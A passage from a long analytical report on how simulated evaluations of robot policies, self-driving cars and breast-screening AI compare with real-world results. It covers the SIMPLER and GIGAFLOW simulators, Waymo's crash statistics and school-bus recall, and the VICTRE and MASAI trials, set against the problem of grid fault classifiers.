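| MMRV | | 0 | 0.13 |
| Average error (percentage points) | | 20 | 9 |

Simulator X scores perfectly on both ranking measures, but it puts policy A's failure rate at 40% when the real rate is 10%. Simulator Y ranks A and B in the wrong order, but its success rates are much closer to the real ones. X is therefore better for choosing between policies, while Y is better for estimating how often the chosen policy will fail.

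SIMPLER reports a real case like X. When the robot had to open a drawer and put an apple in it, the simulator ranked the policies in the right order, and its success rates had a correlation of 0.969 with the real ones. But the best policy succeeded in 40.7% of real trials and only 21.3% of simulated ones. Li and colleagues acknowledged this gap and aimed only to get the order right.

The errors can also be largest for the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a test of two video simulators on eight policies, using a conventional simulator in place of reality. Success rates in one video simulator had a correlation of 0.91 with those in the conventional simulator. The three strongest policies had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% in the conventional simulator, but about 67%, 69% and 67% in the video simulator, where the best policy came last of the three. The correlation was high mostly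 because the video simulator separated good policies from bad ones.

The direction of the error varies too. Simulation underestimated real success in the SIMPLER and PrimeSim examples, whereas *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports simulated scores slightly above the real ones. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that its tasks were easier in simulation, though with only five real runs per task and policy. A developer therefore can't assume that a robot will do at least as well in reality as in simulation. Combining simulated runs with some real ones can correct a consistent error, but measuring that error requires real runs.

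### What a fault decision lacks

Simulation has worked for robots partly because of conditions that don't hold for a classifier used to trip breakers. One is that real robot trials are repeatable and fairly quick. Kadian and colleagues needed only about 40 hours of robot time to show that their simulator was misleading and to check a corrected version. A utility can stage a few artificial faults, but it can't make lightning strike the same line hundreds of times under the same load. The closest equivalent on the grid, Kordowich and colleagues' correlation of 0.92, comes from a few faults at one substation.

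Robots can also fail during testing without much harm. When the hand dropped the cube, someone could put it back, and a policy that failed to finish eight times out of ten was still a major advance. Researchers can stop a test if a failure might do damage. Li and colleagues ended the real drawer tests of one barely trained policy after two trials because it might have damaged the robot. On a power grid, testing an unproven classifier on a live breaker could disconnect customers or leave a fault in place.

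Perhaps the most important difference is feedback. The policy for the robot hand received new observations 12.5 times a second. When it turned the wrong face of the cube, it could usually turn it back, and when the cube slipped, it could change its grip and try again. It also adapted to the cube it was holding. In simulation, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took around four seconds each. Domain randomisation works so well for robots partly because the policy can infer the cube's friction and size by handling it, rather than needing them in advance.

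A fault classifier has to decide from about one cycle of waveform and can't try a small action first to see what happens. It may still catch a missed fault in the next window, but it can't undo a false trip once the breaker has started to open. Automatic reclosing limits the damage, but on a stressed grid, losing the line for even a second may cause further trouble.

Feedback makes robots harder to simulate in one respect. A small error in a generated video changes what the policy sees and therefore what it does next, so errors can build up over a run. Testing a classifier on recorded faults avoids this problem.

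## Self-driving cars: simulated tests and counted road miles

Like a robot, a self-driving car gets constant feedback, but its mistakes can kill people and the worst ones are rare. Developers therefore simulate far more driving than they could do on roads. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, still bases its main safety claims on crashes counted over hundreds of millions of real miles.

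### A driver trained entirely in simulation

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy through self-play, without recordings of human drivers. In self-play, copies of one policy learn by interacting with each other. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, put up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, all controlled by the same neural network. It applied domain randomisation to behaviour by giving each of them random priorities, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic.

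The simulated vehicles drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The eight training maps had only 136 km of road in total, although the simulator stretched and mirrored them at random. The trained policy then beat the best specialised systems on three public benchmarks it had never trained on.

All of these tests were also simulated, although two of the benchmarks start from recordings of real traffic. In GIGAFLOW, the policy drove an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. But for this test they had reduced the random errors in the vehicles' movements and set every vehicle to prioritize safety, unlike in real traffic.

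On Waymax, one of the benchmarks based on recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. At 8 to 14 seconds per scene, that is one avoidable collision every 20 to 35 hours of driving. The scenes include many merges, difficult turns and errors from real sensors, so an hour of them is much harder than an hour of ordinary driving. Even so, the contrast with 17.5 years shows how much a simulated safety record depends on the simulated traffic.

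Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about real roads. Their policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses this by training on simulated camera images, and reports robust driving on benchmarks with real-world observations. *SPACeR* (2025) warns of a problem that may be harder to fix: policies trained by self-play can diverge from human driving and so fail to coordinate safely with people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that a team hoping to deploy a self-play policy in Tartu, Estonia, could not match GIGAFLOW's performance.

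### What Waymo simulates

Waymo (2026) says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds. Engineers can use these worlds to replay a recorded drive with something changed. If the car gave way to another vehicle, for instance, they can check whether it could safely have gone first.

Such a replay can mislead because the other road users were reacting to what the car did during the recorded drive. Suppose a driver braked because the Waymo car signalled and began to merge. In the replay, that driver brakes at the same moment even if new software merges without signalling, so a dangerous manoeuvre looks safe. A replay can also make a safe manoeuvre look dangerous. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recorded car behind keeps going and hits it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

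On nuPlan, another of the benchmarks, the GIGAFLOW policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Four involved simulated pedestrians who could not react and walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. Making the other road users react doesn't fully solve the problem, because their reactions may be unrealistic. Waymax controls other vehicles with a simple formula for following traffic, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute 55.6% of the 187 collisions there to unavoidable behaviour by those vehicles.

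Waymo has also used simulation to test whether its software would have prevented real deaths. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operated. They then replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided the crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the vehicle that had started the conflict. In the 39 simulations where it replaced the vehicle that had to respond, it avoided 32 crashes and made four less severe.

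The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, since many fatal crashes begin with someone speeding, drunk or running a red light, and a car that does none of these things will not start them. Waymo acknowledged the general problem in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), which says that the safety of automated driving would not be in question if it were compared only with drivers at their worst. The 39 responses are more informative, but crashes caused by people can't reveal the crashes that the software's own errors would cause.

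Waymo announced the newest tool, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It generates camera images and matching lidar data (distances measured by laser) for scenes that the cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. It can also change the weather in an existing scene or send the car down a different route. Simulators that rebuild a scene from recordings handle new routes poorly because the cameras never recorded parts of them. The World Model fills in the missing parts with plausible images, which may be wrong. Waymo's announcement gives no measurement of how closely the car's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour in real ones.

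The simulated scenes in the announcement include a flooded cul-de-sac. By 20 April 2026, Waymo had restricted its cars' operation in bad weather because the software might slow the cars but still drive them into standing water on faster roads, according to a recall notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Being able to simulate floods had therefore not ensured that the cars could handle them. The recall does not show that the simulator was inaccurate, because a flooded cul-de-sac is a different test from a flooded fast road.

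### Crashes over 270 million miles

Waymo's road evidence counts "rider-only" miles, which the car drives with no human behind the wheel. The calculation is simple:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile)

Waymo can count its own crashes and miles, but the human crash rate used for comparison is harder to establish. To estimate it for an early comparison over 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo started with police-reported crashes. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), they corrected for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes their peer-reviewed 2025 study, which extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types.

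The 2025 study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's newest figures cover more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

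| Evidence | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction against human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| | | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Over 270 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| | | Crashes with serious injury or worse | 95% |

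Waymo says the 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes. At the benchmark rate, its cars would therefore have had about 1,026 such crashes, but they had about 185, regardless of who was at fault. Reassuringly, the reduction was already 80% at 7.1 million miles, before the service grew almost fortyfold. The 95% figure is less precise because it is based on far fewer crashes.

Deaths are rarer still, at a little over one per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average driving over the same distance would lead to about three. That is too few for a firm comparison. The research organisation RAND has calculated that demonstrating a low death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles or more.

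### Objections to the human benchmark

A company could look good or bad depending on which human crash rate it chose as a benchmark. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite two that differ by a factor of 33: one police-reported crash per 829,000 km nationally, and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Most of that difference probably comes from what counts as a crash and from the density of city traffic.

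One objection to Waymo's figures is that operators of self-driving cars report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report minor crashes. Waymo (2023) argued that a fair comparison should include only events that people would typically report, and counted two of those in its first million driverless miles. Correcting for unreported crashes requires an estimate, which could be wrong. But if the benchmark multiplies reported injury crashes by 1.5 to allow for unreported ones, removing that correction would only lower the 82% reduction to 73%. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to cancel the reduction entirely. For the early 55% reduction in police-reported crashes, a benchmark 2.2 times too high would have been enough.

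Waymo also has a stake in the result, but it publishes its data and methods, and outsiders have made their own comparisons. One is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Its researchers applied their own standard for which crashes the police would record, and judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars met it. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, and the institute concluded that they crash less often than people do.

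Waymo's cars are newer and better equipped than the average car, but this explains little of the difference in insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. But drivers of new cars still include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so none of these figures shows how Waymo compares with a sober and attentive driver.

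The results also apply only to the kind of driving that produced them. The benchmarks on Waymo's safety page are for surface streets and don't cover freeways. In 2026 Waymo restricted freeway driving because its software might let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed, according to another recall notice from NHTSA.

### Passing stopped school buses

In September 2025, Waymo cars began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Traffic law requires drivers to wait while the bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. The cars slowed or stopped, but then set off again too soon.

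Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that moved the car if it was blocking a bus or other priority vehicle. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes treated the car as blocking the school bus and made it drive on, which had not happened before the release.

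Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring detected a car that had slowed to 5 mph and then driven past the extended stop arm. Engineers later identified this as the first known case. They found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. By then a media report of a similar incident in Atlanta had led NHTSA to open an investigation. Waymo installed a fix on all its cars between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

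The recall report does not describe how Waymo had tested the August release around school buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for all relevant tests and simulations, and for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate an error rate. A stopped school bus is easy to simulate, and replaying old encounters with the new software might have exposed the fault, but only if the test checked whether the car remained stopped. A test that counted only collisions would have missed the fault, and Waymo's crash statistics could not reveal it for the same reason.

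Waymo had also validated the fix before installing it, but violations continued. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that five of its 19 recorded violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain the later cases. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars, but its transport director said that two or three more violations followed.

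At least one later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A software test that assumed remote staff always answer correctly would have missed this failure.

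Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Five passed that same bus, and the Austin district records more than 7,000 violations a year. It is unclear whether Waymo's cars do it more often per encounter. But one faulty software release can introduce the same error into thousands of cars within weeks, much as identical inverters can all misread the same fault.

In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

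### What the staged rollout contributed

Waymo expanded in stages, which let it collect road evidence without exposing the public to an untested driving system. At first, trained operators sat behind the wheel and took over when necessary. Waymo then simulated what would have happened if they had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts the collisions in these simulations along with the real ones. The simulations started from real situations, so they needed fewer assumptions about what the cars would encounter. The study's 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, but Waymo did not claim the same for severe ones.

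Crash records from automated cars with safety drivers measure the software and the human together, so they can't replace records from driverless cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated cars with safety drivers in San Francisco crashed about as often as ordinary human drivers, but this doesn't show how often the software alone would have crashed. Waymo had to remove the driver to find out, and it did so first in limited areas, where a serious flaw would have affected fewer people.

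Driving only in limited conditions also lets the operator restrict them further when it finds a problem. When Waymo found the problems with standing water and construction zones, it could stop driving in bad weather or on freeways and continue elsewhere. This protects people only if the operator is willing to do so. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, and the company refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Koopman accused the company of putting operations ahead of safety.

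Some problems appear only when many cars are in service. During a power cut on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars reached dark traffic signals at about the same time and sent remote staff requests to confirm that they could proceed. The cars can normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and staff usually answer such requests promptly. Waymo told California's regulator that there were so many requests that evening that responses slowed down. A trial with a few cars would not have overloaded the staff.

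Miles driven with one software release are also only indirect evidence about the next. Waymo could try each release on a small part of the fleet first, but rare errors would take a long time to appear. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week. The 12 school-bus citations came over seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a trial with 100 cars would have taken about four months to produce one citation. Waymo would probably have noticed the fault sooner, because its own monitoring also catches violations that don't lead to citations.

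## Breast imaging: a simulated trial and a randomised one

Waymo has to compare its cars with an estimated human crash rate, because nobody assigns journeys at random to human drivers and driverless cars. Random assignment is routine in medicine, and breast imaging has had both a trial in which even the patients were simulated and a randomised trial of AI with more than 100,000 women.

### A trial without patients

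Mammography produces a flat X-ray image of the compressed breast, so overlapping tissue can hide a tumour. Digital breast tomosynthesis takes X-rays from a range of angles and combines them into images of thin slices. Researchers imaged about 400 women with both methods and had 31 radiologists read the images, to support an application to replace mammography with tomosynthesis on a Siemens machine. The trial took about four years.

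Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, repeated the comparison entirely on computers. The team works at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and called its trial VICTRE. It had four stages:

1. A program generated 2,986 breasts with randomly arranged fat, glands, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments, and compressed them as a real machine would.
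2. The team inserted lesions into 1,944 of them. Each lesion was either a 5 mm mass with spiky edges or a cluster of five tiny specks of calcium.
3. A physics simulation traced random X-ray paths through each breast to a digital copy of the Siemens detector, once for each method.
4. Thirty computed readers scored small regions of the images for signs of a lesion. Each reader was a statistical model trained on a different set of 100 pairs of regions, with and without a lesion.

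The main measure was the AUC, here the probability that a reader scores a randomly chosen case with a lesion higher than a randomly chosen case without one.

| | Mammography, simulated | Mammography, human trial | Tomosynthesis, simulated | Tomosynthesis, human trial | Gain, simulated | Gain, human trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lesions | 0.901 | 0.818 | 0.960 | 0.861 | 0.059 | 0.043 |
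| Masses | 0.830 | 0.858 | 0.921 | 0.923 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| Calcifications | 0.971 | 0.796 | 0.998 | 0.749 | 0.027 | −0.047 |

Both trials favoured tomosynthesis overall, by similar amounts. The AUCs themselves were much too high in simulation, but most of that error cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

simulated gain = real gain + (error for tomosynthesis − error for mammography)

If the human trial is right, the simulation overstated the performance of mammography by 0.083 and of tomosynthesis by 0.099, so its estimate of the gain from tomosynthesis was off by only 0.016. Many of the simplifications affected both methods. For example, the simulation gave its computed readers the exact location where a lesion might be, whereas a radiologist has to search the whole image. All the masses also had the same shape.

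Errors that affect one method more than the other don't cancel. For calcifications, the simulated AUCs were too high by 0.175 and 0.249, and the simulation showed a gain where the human trial showed a loss. Badano and colleagues point out that their simulated patients never moved, which may have made small calcifications look sharper than in reality. Movement probably matters more for tomosynthesis, which combines 25 exposures. The human result is uncertain because it is based on only 29 calcified lesions, but its 95% confidence interval, about −0.110 to 0.016, just excludes the simulated gain.

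The agreement on the overall gain is weaker evidence than it looks. The human trial's confidence interval runs from about 0.010 to 0.076, so a wide range of simulated gains would have been consistent with it. The simulation's mix of lesions also made the agreement closer. Half of the simulated lesions were masses, but in the human trial masses outnumbered calcifications by 85 to 29. With the human trial's mix, the simulated gain would have been about 0.074.

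VICTRE can't provide an absolute detection rate. Badano and colleagues adjusted the lesions in early tests until performance on mammography was close to published values, so the mammography score was partly an input. They did not analyse tomosynthesis at that stage, so its gain over mammography is a fairer test of the simulator. A detection rate also depends on which cancers women have and on how suspicious an image must look before a radiologist acts. About two thirds of the simulated patients had a lesion, compared with roughly six in 1,000 women at a real screening.

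The computations took about two weeks and the whole project took 1.75 years. Badano and colleagues estimate that the project used a third of the human trial's resources. They see simulated trials as a complement to human ones, and the FDA already has guidance on reporting simulated trials. VICTRE has not made human trials unnecessary. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes a trial of the same two technologies with more than 100,000 real patients.

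### Simulated mammograms for testing AI

The same FDA group later adapted its simulator to test AI models. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) introduced M-SYNTH, a set of about 45,000 simulated mammograms of 1,200 digital breasts. The images vary in breast density, the size and density of the mass, and radiation dose. Researchers can therefore compare a model's results on the same breast at five doses, which would be unethical with a real woman because each image exposes her to more radiation.

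Neural networks trained and tested on M-SYNTH found large, dense masses more easily than small, faint ones, and mostly did worst in dense breasts, which are also difficult for radiologists. Sizikova and colleagues then trained a network on 410 images of real patients and tested it on M-SYNTH. Its scores were generally lower but rose and fell with the same properties of the mass and breast.

This is the reverse of the usual sim-to-real test. It suggests that M-SYNTH can show which kinds of cases a model is more likely to get wrong, but not how often the model would miss a cancer in a clinic. The scores are also imprecise, because each test used only 50 images. If half contained a mass, an AUC of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about ±0.12. Sizikova and colleagues warn that simulated tests may not fully reflect absolute performance, or even trends, in the real world.

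Developers have continued to build on this work. *T-SYNTH* (2025) is another set of synthetic breast images, and *In Silico Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Dataset for the Comparative Analysis* describes simulated tomosynthesis images for comparing models that outline tumours. The latter justifies using VICTRE's software partly by citing studies that found similar grey levels, contrast and texture in simulated and real images. These findings are useful, but they don't establish predictivity, which would require scoring several models on both simulated images and patients. Comparing simulated and real images would not have revealed the sliding flaw in Habitat either.

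### When a model learns the hospital

The best-documented performance gap in medical imaging is between one hospital and another. Models usually train on images of real patients rather than simulated ones, but they can still do well on data like their training data and badly on other data.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

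The network could raise its score by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the combined data, about 73% of the time the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from the NIH. A model that ranks X-rays only by hospital gets all of those pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and the model gets half of these right by chance. Its AUC is therefore about 0.86 without any information about the patient's lungs. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model.

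Neural networks can easily tell where an X-ray was taken. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals. The clues included the markers that staff place in the image to show left and right.

To test the explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well on Indiana's data as on data from those two hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model scored higher on the two hospitals' combined data, but not on Indiana's.

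The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore reflects an inflated first score more than worse performance in Indiana. When Zech and colleagues tested the jointly trained model on each training hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so 0.931 overstated how well it could tell patients in the same hospital apart. The Indiana score is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

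Mammography models can still perform worse when they move to a different setting. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* compares five types of network on mammograms from four countries and reports that AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 after such a move. At 95% specificity, the share of cancers detected fell by 20 to 36 percentage points.

Some commercial systems have performed better, but even these may need a new threshold at each site. If a different machine raises every risk score by the same amount, the ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, but many more healthy women cross the threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a British screening programme in which using the vendor's threshold would have meant recalling 48.3% of women for further tests. Adjusting the threshold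 locally cut this to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the X-ray equipment.

### From stored images to live screening

Medical researchers generally test an AI system in stages, each of which removes an assumption that the previous one had to make.

Most systems start with a retrospective test, in which the AI reads stored images from women whose later diagnoses are known. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, for example, an AI system found 68.3% of cancers and the first radiologist found 68.6%, with the AI's threshold set so that both cleared the same share of healthy women. Such tests are limited because radiologists' past decisions determined who had a biopsy. If the AI flags a woman whom they cleared, any cancer she had will be in the records only if it was found later.

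Long follow-up reduces this problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, but wrongly flagged slightly more healthy women. Its developers estimated that detection would have risen by 17.7% if the AI had replaced the second radiologist.

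They then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites in shadow mode, meaning that it did not affect anyone's care. The live images differed enough from the stored ones that the thresholds needed recalibration, which the large retrospective test had not revealed.

The next stage is to let the AI influence care. In prospective studies in Sweden and Hungary with a combined 71,534 women, radiologists read each mammogram both with and without AI, and one radiologist with AI detected 4% to 5% more cancers than two without. But when every woman gets both methods, researchers can't tell how many cancers each method alone would have left to appear later. Measuring that requires a separate group for each method, and random assignment makes the groups comparable.

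| Type of test | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | M-SYNTH | Whether real patients differ in ways the simulator omits |
| Stored images from the training hospitals | Pneumonia model, AUC 0.931 | Whether the model has learned the hospital |
| Stored images from elsewhere | Pneumonia model in Indiana, AUC 0.815 | Whether the threshold suits live images |
| Shadow mode | Google's system at 12 British sites | How radiologists respond to the AI |
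| Live use with both methods for every woman | Swedish and Hungarian studies | What each method alone would have missed |
| Randomised trial | MASAI | Whether the result holds for other software, equipment and staff |

### The MASAI trial

MASAI is the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to either AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

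In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The system also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists were told to look at the image first without these marks, and they always made the final decision. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

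*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that the screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

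| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. At 50 readings an hour, that saves radiologists about 970 hours. The increase in detection and the saving are both large enough that chance is very unlikely to explain them.

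The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's designers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. Gommers and colleagues therefore describe the rate as non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, while ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as a reduction due to AI.

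The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 50 trials.

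A likely reason is that many of the 76 extra cancers found at screening would not have caused symptoms within two years. If they had all been future interval cancers, the AI group would have had about 17 interval cancers instead of 82. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case AI found them earlier. Others might never have harmed the woman, so finding them would lead to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues were somewhat reassured about this because 53 of the extra cancers were invasive and the lowest-grade cases of the most common non-invasive type did not increase. The next screening rounds should help to show whether AI mainly found cancers earlier, since fewer should then remain to be found in the AI group.

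### How radiologists used the tool

A retrospective test has to assume how a radiologist would respond to the AI. MASAI measured the results of radiologists working with AI, and their response to it mattered a great deal.

The system flagged about 1% of examinations, those with the highest risk, as extra high risk, and radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women flagged and overruled the AI on the other 400 or so. They must usually have been right, because the whole AI group had only 82 interval cancers. Even if all of those were among the 400 women, at least 318 would have had no cancer diagnosis in the follow-up period. Recalling every flagged woman could have increased false positives by 40% or more.

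Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that the trial's designers wanted the risk scores to influence radiologists, expecting them to be more alert with high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 women with a score of 10, but about one for every 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. The unchanged false-positive rate suggests that the scores did not make radiologists recall women too readily. However, Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI.

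Retrospective results would have been a poor guide to the effect on interval cancers. Earlier studies had run the same version of Transpara on the mammograms of women who later developed interval cancers, and 45% had a score of 10. The trial's confidence interval excludes a 45% reduction in interval cancers. A high score leads to a cancer being found only if a radiologist also sees something worth investigating, and thousands of healthy women have high scores too.

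Computer-aided detection shows why it is risky to skip this stage. Many clinics used it before deep learning, and it also marked suspicious areas for radiologists. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which it increased false positives and costs, and one in which diagnoses of non-invasive cancer rose after its adoption but diagnoses of invasive cancer did not. They conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

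MASAI can't separate the effects of its two changes, the triage and the marks on the images. It also tested one version of one AI system, with one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version, 1.7, with version 2.1 on Norwegian data. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but the two versions gave it to about the same share of interval cancers. The newer version looks at least as good, but radiologists might not respond to it in the same way. The MASAI team plans to store its mammograms so that researchers can run updated software on them. That would be much cheaper than a new trial, but it would again be a retrospective test.

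Larger trials are now starting. In November 2026, England launched one that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

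## How the grid's problem differs from the other three

Roboticists repeat real trials, Waymo counts crashes over real miles, and breast-imaging researchers randomly assign patients. Whether a utility can check a simulated result in similar ways depends on factors such as how often real faults occur and how soon mistakes are discovered. High-impedance faults are the hardest cases for the grid. In these faults, current flows through a poor conductor, such as a branch or dry ground, and may be too low for an ordinary relay to detect.

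| | Grid fault classifiers | Robots | Self-driving cars | Breast imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging real failures | Possible with crews and safeguards, usually dozens at a time | Easy and fairly cheap | Possible for some situations, but not serious crashes | Unethical |
| Replaying a real event in the simulator | Possible if engineers know the state of the grid at the time | Possible with recorded commands | Misleading if other road users would have reacted differently | Not possible for a patient, though software can reread stored images |
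| Labelled real events per year | Few per line, thousands at a large utility, many with no known cause | As many as staff have time to run | Many minor events, few severe crashes | Roughly six cancers per 1,000 women screened |
| Time until an error comes to light | Almost none for a false trip, up to years for a missed high-impedance fault | Seconds | None for a crash, weeks for some traffic violations | Up to two years or more for a missed cancer |
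| Differences between sites | Large | Moderate, and often under the developer's control | Large, but the operator chooses where to drive | Large enough that some sites need a new threshold |
| Correction after a first error | Possible after a missed fault, but not after a false trip | Usually possible | Often possible before a collision | Not until the next screening |
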